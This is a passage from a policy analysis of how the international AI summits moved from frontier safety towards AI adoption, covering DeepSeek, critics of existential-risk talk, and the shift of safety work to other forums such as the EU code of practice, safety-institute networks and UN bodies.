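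The drafts are better evidence than the newspaper reports. Transformer's *Leaked* published a draft dated 30 January that does not mention existential risk. The only risks in it are to information integrity, as in the final text. If Washington asked for existential risk to be left out, it either did so within ten days of Trump's inauguration or asked for something the French had already done.

Washington won no changes on its other two conditions. The leaked draft's references to the UN General Assembly, a UN scientific panel and an observatory on AI's energy use all remain in the final text published by the Prime Minister of Canada. By the evening of 6 February, five days before Vance spoke, all EU governments had voted to endorse the statement, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025).

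The sentence about mapping AI governance is also poor evidence of American pressure, because its final wording was already in the draft of 30 January. The Council of the European Union still circulated different wording on 7 February, but the drafters may have later gone back to the January wording, or the EU may have circulated a different version.

France appears to have preferred losing the American signature to removing the language Washington disliked. Transformer had predicted the refusal because the draft emphasised diversity, inclusivity and sustainability. PYMNTS, a business news site, reported that a source close to the organisers also said the refusal was expected.

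The reported conditions are still plausible, because they match what the administration later said in public. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Kratsios called existential risk an "ideological fixation", alongside social equity and climate "catastrophism", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Washington probably wanted existential risk left out, but the French left it out for other reasons.

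### Why the United States signed in New Delhi

The American view of international rules seemed to have hardened by February 2026. In Paris, Vance had called for "international regulatory regimes" that would foster AI instead of strangling it. In New Delhi on 20 February, Kratsios said the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to the Daily Tribune's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The next day, his government appeared among the declaration's endorsers.

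Washington had little to object to in the declaration. In the copy published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, governments promise to work together "while respecting national sovereignty" and describe a charter on access to AI as "voluntary and non-binding". The declaration dropped the Paris Statement's references to inclusivity and human rights. Brookings concluded that the administration might accept voluntary cooperation even though it opposed binding rules and new international bodies. MeriTalk, a site that covers government technology, also saw the declaration as part of a shift towards voluntary safety measures.

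Washington also had a commercial reason to sign, because the declaration encouraged countries to adopt AI and the United States wanted to sell it to them. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presented American technology as a way for allies to build their own "sovereign" AI. The delegation offered public finance for buyers, a scheme to include partner countries' leading AI companies in American export packages, and a Tech Corps within the Peace Corps to help countries install the systems. Refusing to sign would also have offended India, which joined the American-led alliance on semiconductors during the same summit.

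It is harder to show that Washington influenced the wording. The draft that the EU circulated on 10 February was already nearly identical to the final declaration. Fortune (2026) reported that the declaration came out late on Saturday, although many people had expected it on Friday. The delay might suggest last-minute bargaining, but the organisers may have spent the time collecting signatures. On Friday the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw expected at least 70, according to *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026), and the published total was 88.

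The best evidence of American influence is that the declaration omits the word "inclusive". India's government clearly liked the word, since Perrigo saw its posters across Delhi saying that for India, AI stood for "ALL INCLUSIVE". Probably another government objected, or India removed the word because it expected an objection. The United States is the obvious candidate, since it had reportedly fought the same word in Paris, but no published draft or official account confirms this.

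The case is weaker for "safety". Brookings quotes American guidance telling federal agencies to prefer AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient", so the administration did not reject the word everywhere. The phrase "secure, trustworthy and robust" in the New Delhi text resembles language in Trump's AI Action Plan, but "secure" and "trustworthy" were already in the Seoul and Paris texts.

American policy stayed on this course after the summit. Brookings later described two executive actions from the summer of 2026 as "voluntary, security-focused, adoption-first". Meanwhile, China was building up its proposed World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

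### What DeepSeek had achieved

DeepSeek's R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in many intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI showed the first well-known model of this kind, o1, in September 2024. Four months later, R1 performed about as well as o1 on several measures of mathematics and programming in DeepSeek's own tests. On a 2024 mathematics competition for American school students, for example, R1 scored 79.8 percent and o1 scored 79.2 percent.

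The release was also important because DeepSeek let anyone download and modify R1 for free and explained the main training method, which was to reward the model for correct answers. Another reason was that DeepSeek had trained its models on H800s, weaker chips that Nvidia designed for China because of American export controls.

Many reports said that the model had cost less than $6 million to train. That figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the earlier model from which it built R1. The calculation is simple:

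2.788 million chip-hours × $2 per chip-hour = $5.576 million

The $2 is an assumed rental price, and the total covers only V3's final training run. DeepSeek said it excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries, chip purchases and the further training that turned V3 into R1, which the company later put at $294,000. Comparing $6 million with an American company's whole budget was therefore misleading, although DeepSeek had trained a strong model cheaply.

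Nvidia's shares fell by 17 percent on 27 January, a week after the release, because traders feared that cheaper training would reduce demand for expensive chips. It was the largest one-day loss of market value for any company until then. The traders were wrong in the short term, since the large technology companies increased their spending on data centres that year.

### How politicians and companies used it

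People with very different aims used DeepSeek to support their arguments. Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry and also welcomed the prospect of cheaper AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in an essay that DeepSeek made controls on chip exports more important. He thought its low training cost was roughly in line with the existing decline in costs. Some members of Congress wanted to ban the company's app from government devices because it might send data to China.

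In France, an official in Macron's office described the summit as a timely wake-up call for France and Europe. DeepSeek was also evidence for the French AI commission's argument, made a year earlier, that open models could reduce the dominance of a few companies. In India, Vaishnaw cited DeepSeek's reported cost to defend the IndiaAI Mission's modest budget, and within days his government invited proposals for Indian models.

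Chinese speakers emphasised openness and cooperation. The Dayton Daily News' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025) noted that China promotes open-source AI on the grounds that wide access will spread the benefits. At a discussion in Paris, the former diplomat Fu Ying argued that open models were safer because more people could find their faults. Yoshua Bengio replied that criminals could use such models too, though he granted that DeepSeek's openness made its problems easier to spot than ChatGPT's.

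| Speaker | What DeepSeek was a reason for | Older than DeepSeek's release? |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | Competing harder with China | Yes |
| Amodei | Controls on chip exports | Yes, in force since 2022 |
| Macron's office | Investment in French and European AI | Yes, a French aim since at least 2023 |
| Vaishnaw | Spending on Indian models | Yes, approved in March 2024 |
| Fu Ying | Open models | Yes |
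| Members of Congress | Banning the app from government devices | No |

Only the last of these was a new policy. In the other cases, people used DeepSeek to support something they already wanted, and none of them gave it as a reason to take frontier risk off a summit's agenda.

### Two opposite lessons

One possible lesson from R1 is that caution is futile. If a Chinese company with restricted chips can match an American model within four months and then release its own for free, an American developer that holds back adds very little safety and may lose its lead. Someone who accepts this will see a summit on restraint as a waste of time, or as a trap for the more honest participants.

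The opposite lesson is that cooperation has become more urgent. If dangerous capabilities spread within months, as Britain's AI Security Institute later found for hacking skills, no country can protect itself by supervising only its own companies. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the United States, Britain and China all have far more digital infrastructure to defend than any criminal group, so they could start by cooperating against attacks by such groups. Knott, in *Paris AI Summit summary*, recorded a similar argument from a conference just before the summit, that regulating against human-level AI is in both superpowers' "pure self-interest".

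DeepSeek was using an approach that OpenAI had already shown to work, so R1 is evidence that rivals can copy an advance quickly. It is much weaker evidence that they would have made the same advance just as soon if the leader had waited, and the argument for futility depends on that claim.

The argument for cooperation depends on whether China would keep an agreement. In Paris, Chinese vice premier Zhang Guoqing offered to work with other countries on AI security, according to PYMNTS. Ó hÉigeartaigh noted that Chinese experts at the summit also called for cooperation on risk. Vance warned that partnering with authoritarian regimes "never pays off in the long-term". Zhang's speech is little evidence that China would keep an agreement, but the United States did not test his offer at the summit.

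### Did DeepSeek change the summits?

Vance did not name DeepSeek or China in his speech. He came closest when he warned about "cheap tech" that authoritarian regimes subsidise and export, and then cited the adage that people who don't pay for a product are the product. DeepSeek's app was free, so he may have had it in mind, but his examples were security cameras and 5G equipment. Either way, he was using the warning to argue against buying from China, and he gave other reasons for dismissing safety.

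Some commentators implied a stronger connection by mentioning the two events together. South Asia Times' *58 countries except US,UK sign Paris Summit statement for inclusive AI* (2025) called the refusal to sign a message to China, which it said recently "shook the tech world" with DeepSeek. It offered no evidence and even listed China among the countries that refused. The Los Angeles Times (2025) described American, European and Chinese AI policies as rival approaches in a "global race", which reasonably describes the setting but does not explain the text of the statement. Ó hÉigeartaigh mentioned DeepSeek only as a sign of Chinese progress and attributed the mood in Paris to a wish to speed up AI and to politics after the American election.

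The race also began before January 2025. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules two weeks before the Bletchley summit. Both countries still endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, so competition does not stop governments from signing a non-binding text about danger, at least when they see no disadvantage in it.

Bengio suggested a more careful version of the argument shortly before the Paris summit. He said that a competitor far ahead has room to be prudent, so a closer race is worse for safety. By this reasoning, R1 mattered because it shrank the American lead. This could help explain why governments did not return to frontier risk after Paris, but the French had changed the summit's subject the year before, when the lead still looked comfortable.

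Hope of gain also shaped the mood in Paris at least as much as fear of China did. OpenAI executives told Axios that government leaders were more interested in attracting data centres than in discussing safety (*"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit*). OpenAI had an obvious interest in talking about data centres, but the French and Indian investment announcements support its account. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the summit that "the biggest risk could be missing out".

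The American government didn't seem very afraid of losing in New Delhi, either. China was almost absent from the summit, and Kratsios called the United States "the only AI superpower willing and able to truly empower partner nations". Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Perrigo that frontier AI was so concentrated in the United States, with a little in China, that nothing forced a global conversation. On his account, Washington could ignore the summits' original subject because it was ahead and needed little from the other participants.

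## The explanation from criticism of existential-risk talk

The Bletchley summit came at the end of a year of prominent warnings about AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause their largest experiments. In May hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

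These warnings provoked critics who had little else in common, from trade unions to venture capitalists. According to this explanation, their criticism made extinction an awkward subject for a government to raise, and few others wanted to defend it when later hosts dropped the subject.

Experts disagreed about the danger. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey of machine-learning researchers whose median estimate was a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three kinds of AI harm that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was on only 26.8 percent of the lists, followed by the centralisation of power at 23.5 percent and disinformation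 at 22.1 percent.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Researchers who study the harm that AI already does were among the first to object to talk of existential risk. They argued that it spends regulators' limited time on imagined disasters. They also argued that if people talk about AI as a being that might escape, they may forget that the company that built it is responsible for it.

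Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, who wrote "Stochastic Parrots", a well-known critique of language models, made this second point in their reply to the pause letter: "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders" (quoted in Axbom 2023). "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

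Bender and the researcher Alex Hanna listed such harms in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. Their examples include wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, software that helps employers underpay workers, and traumatic work for the people who label violent material. They accused corporate AI labs of using talk of existential risk to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios".

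Two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals made this argument to Rishi Sunak in an open letter. The signatories included Amnesty International and trade union confederations from Britain and the United States. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) reports that they called the summit "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" and gave the example of being "fired from your job by algorithm". They also objected that the workers and communities most affected had hardly any seats at the summit. They thought that solving present problems would also lay the foundations for managing future ones.

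The British agenda concentrated on frontier models, but in the Bletchley Declaration the governments also called for work on fairness, bias and privacy.

The claim that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms is causal, so it needs evidence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, disputes one version of it, in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment, and these draw attention away from present harms. It argues that ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear, that hype need not make people ignore present harms, and that companies have their own reasons to worry about harms that damage their brands. It accepts that executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation could cause distraction.

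Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of existential risk distracts the public from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about existential risks from AI. Others read about immediate risks or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely these harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

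If the critics were right, people who had read about extinction should have rated present harms lower than the control group did. The table shows the differences Hoes and Gilardi found. Each p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested.

| Rating of present harms | First measured | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
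| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 (p below 0.01) | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Seriousness (1–10) | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

Only one result suggested that existential-risk talk distracts people from present harms, the fall of 0.42 in how serious they thought those harms would be. The fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not appear again in the larger third experiment. The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause extinction by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

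These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't push discrimination or job losses out of people's minds. They are much weaker evidence about governments, because a person can worry about two things at once but a two-day summit has a fixed number of sessions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

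The later summits offer a rough test of whether frontier risk had been crowding out present harms. If it had, dropping it should have made room for them. This happened to some extent in Paris, where governments discussed jobs and energy use and kept three references to human rights. In New Delhi, however, "human rights" and "inclusive" disappeared from the declaration as well. The promotion of AI had taken more space from both kinds of risk than either had taken from the other.

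### Open models and the charge of self-interest

Supporters of open models objected instead to who would benefit from the rules. On the eve of the Bletchley summit, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of fear-mongering, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023). He thought they were attempting "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules that are supposed to restrain it. He warned that this would leave a few companies in control of AI.

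The developer of a closed model can monitor its customers and cut them off, but the developer of an open model can do neither once people have downloaded it. A law that made developers responsible for every later use of their models could therefore end open release without explicitly banning it, and the companies selling closed models would lose some of their competitors.

LeCun worked for Meta, which was releasing open models, so he had an interest of his own. Yoshua Bengio, a university researcher, gave much the same warnings as the executives, so the warnings did not come only from companies that might profit from them.

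LeCun also signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, published around the time of the Bletchley summit. The signatories admitted that people can abuse open models, but thought the same was true of closed ones and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They rejected the idea that "tight and proprietary control" was the only protection against society-wide harm.

The list of signatories is the clearest evidence that the critics were converging. It included Arthur Mensch of Mistral and a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, as well as Joy Buolamwini, known for her research on bias in facial recognition, and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a frequent critic of large technology companies. However, the statement does not mention extinction. The signatories opposed the same remedy, but they did not have to agree on how dangerous AI was to do so.

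Their argument is also stronger for some dangers than for others. Outsiders can find and fix bias in a model more easily if the model is open. But if a model can help someone design a pathogen, discovering this after release does not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

### The cost of caution

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, made the investors' case in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), published two weeks before the Bletchley summit. He argued that growth comes only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, he said, only technology can sustain growth. He expected AI to prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and pandemics, and concluded that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He called the deaths that AI could have prevented "a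 form of murder".

He had a reasonable point, even if he exaggerated it. Delay has victims, and they are hard to identify, because nobody knows who would have lived if a treatment had arrived a year earlier. But this is only half of the calculation. In terms of lives, a delay is worth its cost if

reduction in the probability of catastrophe × lives at stake > lives lost to the delay

Andreessen counted only the lives that AI could save. Fortune (2023) objected by asking about the lives it could "just as theoretically end", and whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in medicine. The governments at Bletchley planned to test a few of the most powerful models, not to slow AI in medicine. Such tests would hardly delay a tool for detecting tumours, though powerful models and medical tools are harder to separate when one general-purpose model serves as both.

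In poorer countries the argument is more about access than about total growth. A country with too few doctors and teachers could gain a great deal from AI, but if it has no frontier developer, it can do little about frontier risk by itself. Pouget thought this gave France an advantage in 2024, because openness and innovation were "more inspiring than a focus on future risks" to countries that feared missing out. Narendra Modi argued similarly in Paris that governance was about more than managing risks. The signatories of the Mozilla statement also included Pelonomi Moiloa of Lelapa AI, a South African company, and Sharad Sharma of iSPIRT, an Indian technology think tank.

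But a country without frontier developers would still suffer from a catastrophe that began elsewhere, so it has good reason to want some influence over how American and Chinese companies manage the danger. The summits were one of the few places where it could ask for that influence. India would not have lost any computing power by including a sentence about severe risk.

Investors and the Indian hosts could both say that missing out on AI's benefits was the greater danger, but they wanted different policies. Andreessen trusted free markets to spread the benefits, while India's organisers wanted governments to help widen access to data, computing power and models.

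### Who is a "doomer"?

"Doomer" is a usually dismissive word for someone who thinks advanced AI could well cause a catastrophe. Fortune (2026) describes the "AI doomer mindset" as the belief that AI without constraints will do humanity more harm than good. The word became common among critics of very different kinds.

Andreessen used the term "doomers" in a June 2023 essay that compared AI to alcohol under Prohibition, when Baptists wanted a ban for moral reasons and bootleggers profited from it. He cast sincere believers in AI risk as the Baptists and companies hoping for protective rules as the bootleggers. "The problem with the Bootleggers is that they win," he wrote, as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. Bender and Hanna, who share few of his views, also wrote of "AI doomers", though in quotation marks.

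David Sacks, a technology investor who became President Trump's adviser on AI, later brought the word into American government. He said in August 2025 that "Doomer narratives were wrong", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). Three months later he blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for Americans' dislike of AI, as Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*.

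The word "doomer" covers both someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent and someone who thinks it almost certain, and it lumps together separate dangers. In August 2025, Sacks argued that five American companies were competing closely, so no single model seemed likely to dominate the others. That was a fair reply to people who feared a monopoly, but it did not address biological weapons or loss of control, and Bengio had argued that a close race makes companies less careful. By 2026 even some officials were reconsidering, and Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* applied the word to the administration.

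### Model testing without the extinction framing

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wanted to keep most of the work on frontier safety and drop only the talk of extinction. Two weeks after the Paris summit, he wrote in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (MacCarthy, 2025) that such talk had embarrassed policymakers, but they were afraid to dismiss it. He said they had settled on the term "AI safety" because it was vague enough to cover both practical risks and runaway machines.

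He thought this vagueness had harmed the AI safety institutes. The British and American institutes had jointly tested models such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for real dangers before release, yet many people saw the institutes as "hot-beds of concern about existential risk". He hoped that testing would be easier to defend without that association. The dangers he considered urgent included chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation, and he also wanted the institutes to test for bias.

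This critique is probably the most useful to a government because it includes a programme of work. But MacCarthy gave the Paris summit too much credit. He regretted that Britain and the United States had not signed the Paris Statement, which would have confirmed that speculative risks were now marginal, although the statement had also dropped most of the risks he considered urgent. It mentions neither biological weapons nor cyberattacks.

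The two kinds of risk are also hard to separate in practice. At Seoul, ministers named both helping with weapons and escaping human oversight as capabilities that might call for thresholds. An institute with early access to a model can test for both.

MacCarthy quoted two of the people he disagreed with, both of whom expressed alarm more than they answered the criticism. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said, "You cannot have innovation without safety." Max Tegmark, the head of the Future of Life Institute, complained that the Paris summit had "guillotined" the process begun at Bletchley.

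Bengio had a better reply. According to Axios, he wrote that the major risks were so near that world leaders had to give them far more weight. The critics' contrast between present and distant harms holds only if the dangers are distant. If loss of control could happen within a few years, it is prudent to prepare for it.

### Did the summits securitise AI?

Critics also object to securitisation, which means presenting AI as a security threat, because it helps governments justify secrecy or the suspension of normal rules. This weakens the usual checks on power even if the threat is real.

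Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 25 American texts by government bodies, technical organisations and news media. They found two ways of talking about AI as a security problem:

- In the language of threat, the speaker names an adversary and calls for urgent, exceptional action.
- In the language of risk, the speaker looks for the causes of possible harm and proposes precautions, mostly through ordinary regulation.

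Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 described AI mainly in terms of risk. The scientific organisations tended to describe AI as a danger to all of humanity. This framing calls for cooperation between countries but can clash with each country's concern for its own security. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells concluded that governments should manage AI's risks through normal policy, because this makes lasting cooperation easier.

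By that standard, the Bletchley summit was fairly harmless. Despite its grave language, its measures were limited to a non-binding declaration, voluntary tests and a scientific report. The French had a stronger case against American rules on computing power, which could restrict foreign developers in the name of safety. Pouget feared that other countries would accept such rules as "the price of access to the technology", even if the rules concentrated AI development in a few places.

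The change of agenda did not remove this problem, as governments shifted from discussing a shared danger towards discussing protection from one another. In Paris, JD Vance warned about authoritarian adversaries, which was much closer to the language of threat than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the New Delhi drafters replaced "safe" with "secure".

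### What the critics wanted instead

The critics could all welcome the end of the Bletchley agenda, but no single replacement could have satisfied them.

| Critics | What they wanted | What the New Delhi Declaration offered |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers of present harms | Accountability, protection for workers, seats for those affected | Voluntary projects and no mention of human rights |
| Supporters of open models | Open release and public scrutiny | Open-source applications "where appropriate" |
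| Technology investors | Few restrictions | No binding rules |
| Advocates for poorer countries | Access to computing power, data and training | A voluntary charter on access |
| MacCarthy | Tests of frontier models for weapons and cyber risks | A sentence on "potential security aspects" |

Researchers who study AI's present harms did worst from the summits' change of focus. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* calls for regulation to bring transparency, accountability and an end to exploitative labour. The outcome was closest to what Andreessen wanted, and he opposed these researchers as much as he opposed Bengio. His manifesto condemns "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" along with "existential risk".

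### Did the critics influence governments?

The link is easiest to document in France. Anne Bouverot and Jean-Noël Barrot, the French digital minister, signed the Mozilla statement at about the time their government endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. LeCun and Mensch, who both sat on the French AI commission that Bouverot co-chaired, signed it too. The commission called existential risk hypothetical and warned about concentrated power, repeating arguments that some of its members had already made in public. Some of the critics were advising the government and one was in charge of the Paris summit, so they didn't need to lobby its organisers.

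In the United States, too, critics took jobs in government, most obviously Sacks. Vance claimed that the companies asking for regulation would often benefit from it, which is the same argument Andreessen made about bootleggers and LeCun made about regulatory capture. It is unclear whether Vance took it from either of them, since economists have made the same point about many other industries.

Indian officials said that the worst fears had not come true and that AI should serve development. These were their own arguments, and there is no need to suppose they borrowed them from Western critics. In Britain, the AI Safety Institute's new name suited MacCarthy, but he published his article ten days after the government announced the change. The same announcement also removed bias from the institute's focus, which was contrary to what he and researchers of present harms wanted.

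Criticism alone also doesn't explain the timing. The reply to the pause letter by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors, Andreessen's two essays, LeCun's accusations and the unions' protest all came before the Bletchley summit opened, and 28 countries endorsed its declaration anyway. The objections had more influence when people who shared them were organising a summit.

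The explanation is least certain about the summit guests' silence on extinction. MacCarthy wrote that talk of extinction embarrassed policymakers, but he named none of them. British ministers, at least, were still willing to discuss severe risks in other terms, as Peter Kyle did in his 2025 letter to Parliament.

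## The explanation that safety work moved to other forums

According to this explanation, later hosts could drop frontier safety because specialised bodies had taken it over. A government that stopped raising severe risks at the summits may still have been working on them elsewhere. If so, the declarations make the decline in safety work look larger than it was, because they record only what governments discussed at the summits.

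The idea is reasonable because heads of government seldom do technical work themselves. For example, a committee of central bankers and supervisors in Basel sets the international rules on how much capital banks must hold, and nobody takes this as a sign that leaders have lost interest in banking crises.

By late 2026 there were plenty of candidates.

| Forum | Began | Members | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
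| Network of AI safety institutes | November 2024 | Nine countries and the EU | None; members share methods |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Act in force August 2024, code of practice July 2025 | 27 countries; covers any developer selling in the EU | Since August 2026, the European Commission can inspect models, restrict sales and impose fines |
| UN scientific panel | Agreed September 2024, set up August 2025 | 40 experts | One report a year |
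| UN Global Dialogue | Agreed September 2024, first held July 2026 | All UN members | Discussion only |
| G7 reporting process | Code of conduct October 2023, reporting February 2025 | G7 countries and volunteer companies | None |
| US–China talks | May 2024, resumed September 2026 | Two governments | Whatever the two leaders agree |
| Company safety frameworks | September 2023; California's law in force January 2026 | Frontier developers | California can seek fines |

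### The network of institutes

The network of AI safety institutes comes closest to having taken over work directly from the summits. The leaders at the Seoul summit said they wanted such a network, and the institutes launched it in San Francisco six months later. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China and India are not members.

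In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations that would study the risks of advanced AI and suggest solutions. It planned joint work on research, testing, guidance and inclusion, and qualified all four with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The network cannot make developers hand over models or governments act on test results.

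In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the body's name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The announcement presented testing mainly as a way to build the public trust that AI adoption needs. The change came two months before the New Delhi summit, so the language of the forum that was supposed to handle frontier safety was shifting in the same direction as the language of the summits.

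The work itself changed less. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a report from Britain's AISI, describes the network's first guidance document, written for independent testers. The guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable and bring out everything a model can do. The last matters for safety because a tester who fails to bring out a dangerous ability may wrongly conclude that the model lacks it. The Canadian institute also wrote about which details of weapons and hacking tests to keep secret. The network plans to work on AI agents next.

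All this helps governments measure danger, but their access to the models depends on separate national arrangements. The US testing body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. In June a presidential order added a voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days with a model before release. Brookings noted that the order does not directly mention testing and rules out compulsory licensing.

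### From company promises to law

Anthropic published the first company safety framework in September 2023, and at the Seoul summit sixteen companies each promised to write one. Some places have since made these frameworks a legal requirement, which is the best evidence for this explanation.

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. A month before those duties took effect, a group of independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, finished a code of practice that explains how to comply. Signing is optional, but developers that don't sign must show that they meet the duties in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. No Chinese company was on the first list of signatories.

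The safety chapter applies only to the most powerful models and closely resembles the Seoul commitments:

- The developer assesses four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people.
- It decides in advance how much of each risk is acceptable, and explains why.
- It goes ahead with a model only if the risks are acceptable by those criteria.
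- It reports serious incidents to the authorities.

French developers therefore now have duties concerning loss of control, which the organisers in Paris had left off their agenda.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No summit had comparable powers. Four months is too short to judge how firmly the Commission will use its powers.

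California passed its own law, SB 53, in September 2025. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents to the state, which can seek a fine of up to $1 million for a violation. New York enacted a similar law that December, and according to Brookings the two states have coordinated on what counts as an incident. Although the fine is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, a developer now breaks the law if it violates its own framework, rather than risking only embarrassment as it did under its Seoul promise.

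The G7 process is much weaker. The seven governments issued a code of conduct for AI developers two days before the Bletchley summit, as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. Since February 2025 companies have been able to report voluntarily to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, on how they follow the code, but nobody penalises a poor answer. Officials updated the reporting framework in May 2026, but Brookings found that the G7 leaders did not mention the process in any of their texts at the Évian summit in France that June. They did adopt a declaration on protecting children online.

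### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In September 2024 the UN's members agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting on AI governance. They settled the details eleven months later in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel has 40 members, with no more than two from any country. It must write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year and may not deal with military AI. The General Assembly will decide later whether to continue the panel or the meeting.

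The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and its first full report is due in 2027. Bengio, one of its two chairs, said that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm (United Nations, 2026). The chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought that doing so would politicise the evidence.

The first Global Dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. "Safe, secure and trustworthy" AI was one of the Dialogue's four themes, but the chairs' summary, reproduced in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, does not include frontier safety among its four areas of emerging agreement. Those areas are AI for development, the gaps between countries, human rights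 and the protection of children, and international cooperation.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres came closest to the Bletchley idea that a powerful model should be presumed dangerous. He asked companies to prove that their systems are safe before release, but only if children can access them, according to the United Nations.

The consultations before the meeting may explain the summary. They drew over 1,500 written submissions, and Brookings reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI) first. Most other groups put safety first. This weakens the idea that safety work simply moved to another forum. Governments that cared most about access in New Delhi brought the same preference to Geneva, and the same members will tend to reach similar conclusions in a new forum.

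Some of the experts Brookings convened afterwards were more hopeful. They thought the panel's report had moved the UN's discussion beyond capacity-building into safety and security.

### The United States and China

American and Chinese officials first held talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit. They held no second round before Joe Biden left office. In May 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to resume the talks, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

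Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York that September. Within days, both governments announced a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) wrote that it was unclear what kind of incident the channel would cover or what a warning would contain.

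In November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China did not attend the second day of the Bletchley summit, which was about this kind of testing.

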